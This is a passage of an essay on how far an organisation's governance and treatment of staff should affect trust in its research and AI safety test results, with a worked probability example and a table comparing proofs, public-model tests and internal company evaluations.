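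### Does bad conduct count against a technical result?

Evidence that an organisation is badly governed or treats its staff harshly should count against its research only as far as readers must take the organisation's word for the results. Mathematicians can check the proofs in MIRI's paper on logical induction line by line, so Jessica Taylor's account of working at MIRI, even if entirely right, has no bearing on whether those proofs are correct.

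An announced pass is weaker evidence when outsiders cannot check the result. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an organisation would announce a pass whatever its test had shown. In the original example with one test, an announced pass should then raise the reader's belief to about 68 per cent instead of 75. If the chance is 50 per cent, the figure falls to about 59. Evidence about how the organisation is run matters because it should affect the reader's estimate of that chance.

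Only some kinds of bad conduct greatly affect the weight of a safety claim. If managers rush tests to meet a launch date or punish people who bring them bad results, readers have good reason to doubt a report that a model passed. Secret non-disparagement agreements matter too, because the people best placed to contradict the company may have promised not to. Long hours and burnout are weaker evidence. Tired people make more mistakes, but plenty of unpleasant laboratories have produced excellent science. The complaints about dating at Redwood's shared office are a reason to think twice about working there, but they are almost no help in judging Redwood's papers.

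| Kind of result | Example | What outsiders can do | How much the organisation's conduct matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof, or a test with public code and data | MIRI's logical induction paper | Check every step | Hardly at all |
| A test of a model that anyone can use | A published refusal rate for a public chatbot | Run a similar test, if the model has not changed | A little |
| A finding from private records that an evaluator has examined | METR's account of the Hugging Face attack | Judge the evaluator and its terms of access | A good deal, especially if the organisation chose the records |
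| A company's test of an internal model | Anthropic's 24-hour alignment test of Mythos Preview | Read what the company says | A great deal |

Good conduct does not prove a safety claim either, because a kind employer with an independent board can still design a bad test, and its staff may trust each other too much to notice.

Rerunning a published test also protects readers only against errors and fabricated results. If a company ran three tests and published only the one its model passed, an outsider who repeats that test will probably see the model pass again and won't learn about the two failures. To find them, outsiders have to choose their own tests, which they can do with a public model but not with one the company keeps to itself.
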